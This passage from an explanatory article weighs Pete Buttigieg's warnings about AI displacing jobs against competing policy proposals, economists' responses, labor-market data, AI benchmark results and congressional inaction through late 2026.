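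Buttigieg returned to the subject on a British podcast on August 3, 2026. According to the episode notes for The Diary Of CEO's *Secretary Pete Buttigieg* (2026), he gives his view of who should share in AI's gains, and one chapter is called "Could Worker Ownership of AI Actually Work?" The producers wrote those notes, and the chapter title doesn't show how he answers the question. Worker ownership could also be much narrower than a public dividend. If it meant shares for employees of AI companies, it would not help a clerk displaced at an insurance firm.

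When the hosts of All-In asked Buttigieg whether he would ever support a wealth tax, he said, "In principle, maybe." He compared it to a property tax and said the wealthiest Americans paid too little, partly because less and less of what they gain counts as income. He wanted any change to stop short of "crushing wealth creation", and said a proposed 5 percent tax on California's billionaires sounded like more than he would support, though he did not know its details. His answer was more guarded than in the October 2019 debate, when he supported a wealth tax. He did not connect the idea to AI, but it could apply to fortunes made from AI. If a founder's shares in an AI company gain $10 billion in value, the founder owes no income tax on the gain until selling them.

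### How his ideas compare with fuller plans

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, another possible 2028 candidate, has put a program into a bill. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a set of endorsements published by his office, describes a tax on big technology companies and an AI Horizon Fund. The money would go to job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. The endorsements focus on the bill's merits. In one, Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said the policies would help people starting their careers as well as those displaced in mid-career.

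Kelly's approach is similar to what Buttigieg did for South Bend's trash collectors. It spends money on the people who are harmed, so a modest tax goes further than it would if the money were split into checks for every adult. As in South Bend, though, training helps only the workers who take it up.

Another idea is a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models process and that companies commonly use to set their prices. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a version in May 2025 in which the government would take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. On $100 billion of revenue, that would raise $3 billion, or $11 per adult. A fixed charge on each token would instead keep raising money as use grew, even if prices collapsed. But it would charge a student getting help with an essay at the same rate as a company replacing its call center.

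Sanders has gone furthest, proposing a 50 percent public stake in AI companies. Under the same assumptions as before, half of companies worth $10 trillion would pay each adult about $741 a year. A stake that size could also carry voting rights, and with them a say in what the companies build. But the government would profit from the growth of companies it was supposed to restrain. By then, interest in public ownership extended beyond the left. Garekar (2026) reported in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* that policymakers were exploring government stakes in AI firms as Trump prepared to host the firms' leaders.

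Buttigieg's principles are compatible with nearly all of this. He has not chosen between a tax and an ownership stake, set a rate, or said whether the money should go to everyone or only to people who lose work. Beeton pointed out that Buttigieg holds no office and so lacks the platform other contenders have for announcing policy. That explains why he has no bill or executive order to his name, but he could have published a written plan for his large online readership without holding office.

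He would also have to deliver the help quickly. On All-In he defended a roughly $7 billion program for electric vehicle chargers, which critics had mocked for building so few. He said the department had let each state design its own scheme and had insisted on American-made chargers. It accepted the delays this would cause because most of the chargers would not be needed until about 2030. Such delays were reasonable for chargers but would be harmful for workers who, on his own forecast, could lose their jobs within three or four years. The government can send cash much faster. In 2020 the Treasury began sending pandemic payments within about three weeks of the law's passage. But it borrowed the money to do so, and Buttigieg told the same hosts that the country's debt path was "not sustainable".

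## What have others made of the warning, and how has it held up?

Few prominent people have answered Buttigieg directly. The best-known response came about a week after his July 2025 interview, in NPR's *An AI expert on the future of our workforce*. Steve Inskeep played Buttigieg's forecast about entry-level jobs to Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has long studied AI and work, and asked whether Buttigieg was right to raise the concern. "Yeah, he's spot on," Brynjolfsson said.

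### Economists, journalists and critics

Brynjolfsson agreed that AI was advancing enormously while people paid very little attention to adapting the economy. He called the comparison with the industrial Midwest "very apt", because the country had left behind many of the people who lost out from trade. But he was answering a question about the concern in general, and did not endorse the figure of half of entry-level jobs or the idea that AI could be 100 times as disruptive as the loss of the auto jobs. He also pointed out that new jobs were appearing as old ones went. The early effects he described were in software and call centers, which is much narrower than "whole categories of jobs".

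His first remedy was retraining, especially in management and interpersonal skills, because he expected each worker to direct several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking a flight). Inskeep was doubtful, saying that retraining in the Midwest had sounded good but hadn't helped people very much, and that the emphasis on education may just have raised its price. Brynjolfsson replied that educated people still earn more. They do, but their higher pay mostly reflects what employers paid for education before software could do much of a graduate's work. Buttigieg's experience in South Bend, where only half the displaced trash collectors took the city's offer, somewhat supports Inskeep's doubt.

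Inskeep noticed that his audience cared more about Buttigieg's remarks on Jeffrey Epstein and transgender children in sports than about his remarks on AI. In *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, Gregory Warner saw this as a sign of how readily people ignore such warnings. Warner, a former NPR correspondent, was working on a podcast about AI and had wondered why so few people were discussing it. The reception of one interview is weak evidence about a whole society, but it fits Buttigieg's complaint.

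At least one reader of the essay who worried about AI catastrophes wondered whether Buttigieg privately shared that fear. His phrase "terrifying challenges" is consistent with it, but he gave the physical dangers only a sentence before moving on to work and wealth, which would be an odd choice for someone who thought human extinction was likely. In September 2026 he said on television that "of course" AI threatened humanity, which made his view clearer but doesn't show what he believed fifteen months earlier, when he wrote the essay.

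Published criticism that names Buttigieg and addresses the warning seems to be rare. The sharpest attack on his view of automation came from the left in 2019 and concerned past job losses. Buttigieg had said that automation eliminated six times as many jobs as trade did between 2000 and 2010. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, replied that this was roughly right but beside the point, like saying that Nebraska gets more rain in a year than in the storm that floods it. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, he argued, the same output needs 2 percent fewer workers each year, so a workforce of 134 million "loses" about 27 million jobs in a decade. In his account, such losses are normal and in principle bring higher wages and shorter hours, whereas the loss of 3.4 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, as the trade deficit soared, devastated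 whole communities.

Baker's argument weakens Buttigieg's account of history more than his warning. If sudden losses do the harm, Buttigieg is right to worry about the speed he expects from AI. Baker also provides a useful test by noting that productivity had grown by only 1.3 percent a year over the previous decade. That rate would jump if the economy kept up its output without half its entry-level workers.

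JD Vance disputes the same history from the right, though he was answering a journalist, not Buttigieg. NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone's Job* quotes him as writing that the link between automation and job loss in the 1990s and 2000s was "very weak", and that offshoring, outsourcing and migration did most of the damage. If he is right, software could still affect jobs more now than factory robots did then, but Buttigieg would lose his main precedent.

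Other skeptics were not replying to him either. Fortune's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025) reports that David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, criticized "doomer" predictions in August 2025. A month later another White House adviser, Jacob Helberg, said that fears of mass job loss were overhyped and that new opportunities would emerge, as they had with computers, according to Axios' *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers* (2025). Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, has argued that the "last mile" of human work will be hard to automate.

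*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents the most developed opposing view, that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policy. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so it accepts that AI may transform society. Buttigieg made the same comparisons, but he differs on timing. He expects the changes within four years, while electricity took decades to reach most factories. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the labor debate describes a similar split. The people it calls alarmed expect AI to keep improving quickly and companies to adopt it with little friction, while those it calls patient expect errors and the difficulty of reorganizing businesses to slow adoption. The two groups also disagree about how many new jobs the gains would create.

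### The jobs forecast so far

Dario Amodei made a similar forecast in May 2025, but only about white-collar jobs. He gave a figure that can be checked, unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported in March that he now avoids specific predictions about the scale of disruption and describes it as "unusually painful". The article also cited a survey of chief financial officers, which implied that AI would eliminate about 502,000 of 125 million roles in 2026, or 0.4 percent.

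The best evidence of harm comes from Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of workers at its client firms, and ranked occupations by "exposure", or how much of the work AI can do or assist with. They then compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations within the same firms, so that a firm's own troubles would not look like an effect of AI. Their first version, in August 2025, found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs. In May, Fortune (2026) cited their later figure of 16 percent since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

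The 16 percent decline is relative to the least exposed jobs. If employment of young people in those jobs had grown by 10 percent, their employment in the most exposed jobs would be only about 8 percent below where it started. The decline also applies to only some of the jobs young people hold. If a fifth of young workers held the most exposed jobs, a 16 percent loss there would come to about 3 percent of all young people's jobs, far less than half.

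Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, points out that the same researchers found entry-level employment growing in jobs where AI assists workers instead of replacing them. That makes the outlook less bleak, but it also strengthens the case that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general hiring slump would spare those jobs.

The Yale Budget Lab, which looks at the whole labor market, reported in April 2026 that its data "largely reflects stability". It compares how quickly the mix of occupations has shifted since ChatGPT's release with the pace in earlier periods, such as the arrival of the internet. The Yale and Stanford findings can both be right, since a fall in employment among people in their early twenties in certain jobs is too small to noticeably change a national average.

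Two other results fall in between. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in May 2026 that employment had fallen 0.2 percent in 18 exposed occupations and risen 0.8 percent everywhere else. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found employment in the most exposed sectors down about 1 percent since late 2022. Workers under 25 suffered most, mainly because employers weren't creating new entry-level jobs.

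Casey Newton asked Kathryn Anne Edwards, a labor economist, about both results in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. She called the 18 occupations "illustrative, but not definitive". The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in the spring of 2022, and by her account the labor market peaked about three months later, before ChatGPT existed. When many people are looking for work, employers can demand a degree or three years' experience for what used to be a first job. She thinks this explains almost everything happening to young workers, and that AI explains some of it for some of them. The Stanford comparison within firms answers only part of her objection, because high interest rates might lead a company to cut its junior programmers and keep its receptionists.

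Edwards believes that AI is already destroying some jobs and creating others, and that nobody may ever know the totals. She rejects the idea of a permanently idle class, arguing that the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months and that the exposed jobs are too few in a workforce of 170 million. The second argument is strong if AI can do mostly programming jobs, but weaker if it becomes able to do bookkeeping, sales and administrative jobs too.

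Even so, her conclusion is close to Buttigieg's. She thinks the United States is badly prepared for mass unemployment and should fix unemployment insurance however many people AI displaces, because plenty of people already need the help. Her plan has three stages: a short, generous benefit for almost anyone out of work, a longer one with counseling, and a program for people who still can't find a job. People could claim the first benefit at an office without a former employer's consent. The plan would fill much of the gap in Buttigieg's suggestion that help should grow with the disruption, and the case for it doesn't depend on his forecast being right.

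Jed Kolko, a senior Commerce Department official under Biden, is more cautious. In July, EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) summarized his view that AI's effects are visible in stock prices, investment and demand for electricity, but not very much in labor markets, "at least not yet". In late October, *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (Hallas, 2026) reported experts' view that the job market had turned out far better than forecast, even in industries considered sensitive to AI.

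The national figures are consistent with their view so far. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Youth unemployment was 7.6 percent in April, down from a peak of 9.2 percent in 2025, according to Federal Reserve data that Fortune (2026) cited. Neither rate counts people who have given up looking for work or stayed in college because they couldn't find a first job.

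Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month. The count could be too high or too low. Edwards notes that investors reward a company for saying it has adopted AI, and Rogers (2026), in *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later*, blamed hype for the slump in hiring. But the count also misses jobs that companies decided not to fill. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its trend, which is more than the number of layoffs, but those jobs won't do much for laid-off workers who lack construction skills, such as graphic designers.

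### What AI can do now

AI has changed much faster than employment. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

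A freelance project comes with a written brief and a clear end, while an employee also has to work out what a colleague meant and remember what went wrong last time. Someone also has to check the work of a tool that fails on more than half its projects. Two other leading models scored only about 21 percent in the same comparison, so a business's results would depend heavily on which model it bought.

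Still, the gain makes the steady employment figures less reassuring. Most of the studies cover hiring decisions that companies made when the best agents could complete almost none of this work. Businesses also need time to buy a system, test it and reorganize around it, so the effects of models from late 2026 may not show up in the statistics until 2027 or 2028.

The three or four years Buttigieg gave end in mid-2028 at the earliest. AI has not caused heavy unemployment so far, but the change he predicted could still come, either suddenly or gradually. The evidence supports a narrower version of his warning, that young people are already finding fewer openings in some office jobs. For the number he gave to prove right, the change would have to be far bigger than anything researchers have measured.

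### Attention and laws

Buttigieg's claim about politics is easier to check, because he was describing the present. In mid-2025 he said that many people were talking about AI but almost nobody in government was preparing for it.

Democrats were still divided over AI that December. According to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*, Governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan were welcoming data centers for the jobs. Whitmer promoted an OpenAI project that she said would bring 2,500 construction jobs and just over 450 permanent on-site jobs. Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna wanted strict regulation and protection for displaced workers. The Teamsters union wanted a human operator in every self-driving truck.

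During 2026, Democratic governors became more demanding of data center developers. Axios described Shapiro and others asking developers to pay for their own power. It also listed Buttigieg, who had called for "a new social contract", among the possible presidential candidates with early ideas about AI. In August, though, Democratic strategists told Axios that the party's 2028 hopefuls had been too slow to find a clear populist message. The pollster Adam Carlson called Democrats "overly cautious".

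Barack Obama gave Democrats similar advice in September. At an event with Hakeem Jeffries, he said they should campaign on AI with plans for safety and for protecting children, and should ask in concrete terms "what does it mean if there's going to be job displacement", where it would hit and how they would respond. The Associated Press's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) set this beside Trump's reply to calls for a slowdown. Trump said that unnamed "negative forces" were raising things that "won't happen", and that "whoever wins with AI wins".

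Obama's questions were close to the ones Buttigieg had asked fifteen months earlier, but there is no good evidence that Buttigieg brought AI into the campaign. By then, data centers had caused local disputes over electricity bills, water and farmland across the country, and the heads of the AI companies were themselves asking for a slower pace. Either would have made AI a campaign issue without him.

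Congress paid attention to AI but still did not act. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that in mid-September a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but unlikely to do it quickly. Two days later, the House had left early until after the elections, according to McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026). The following week, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

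Democrats were an obstacle too. Hashim reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms and had signaled strong opposition to an earlier House bill, which he thought was the best so far. Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical as well. When Buttigieg asked on television what Congress had been doing all this time, he aimed the question at Johnson, but the complaint in his essay included his own party and was closer to the truth.

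Democrats won both houses in November by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to lead the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, and that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

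By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither general safety rules for advanced AI nor a program for the workers it displaces. About two weeks after the elections, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, who served in the cabinet with Buttigieg, told a Harvard audience that she had "almost no confidence" in the federal government to address the threat to jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). She has started a bipartisan effort with Eric Holcomb, who was governor of Indiana while Buttigieg was mayor of South Bend. Someone who sees AI as normal technology could instead call Congress's inaction patience.
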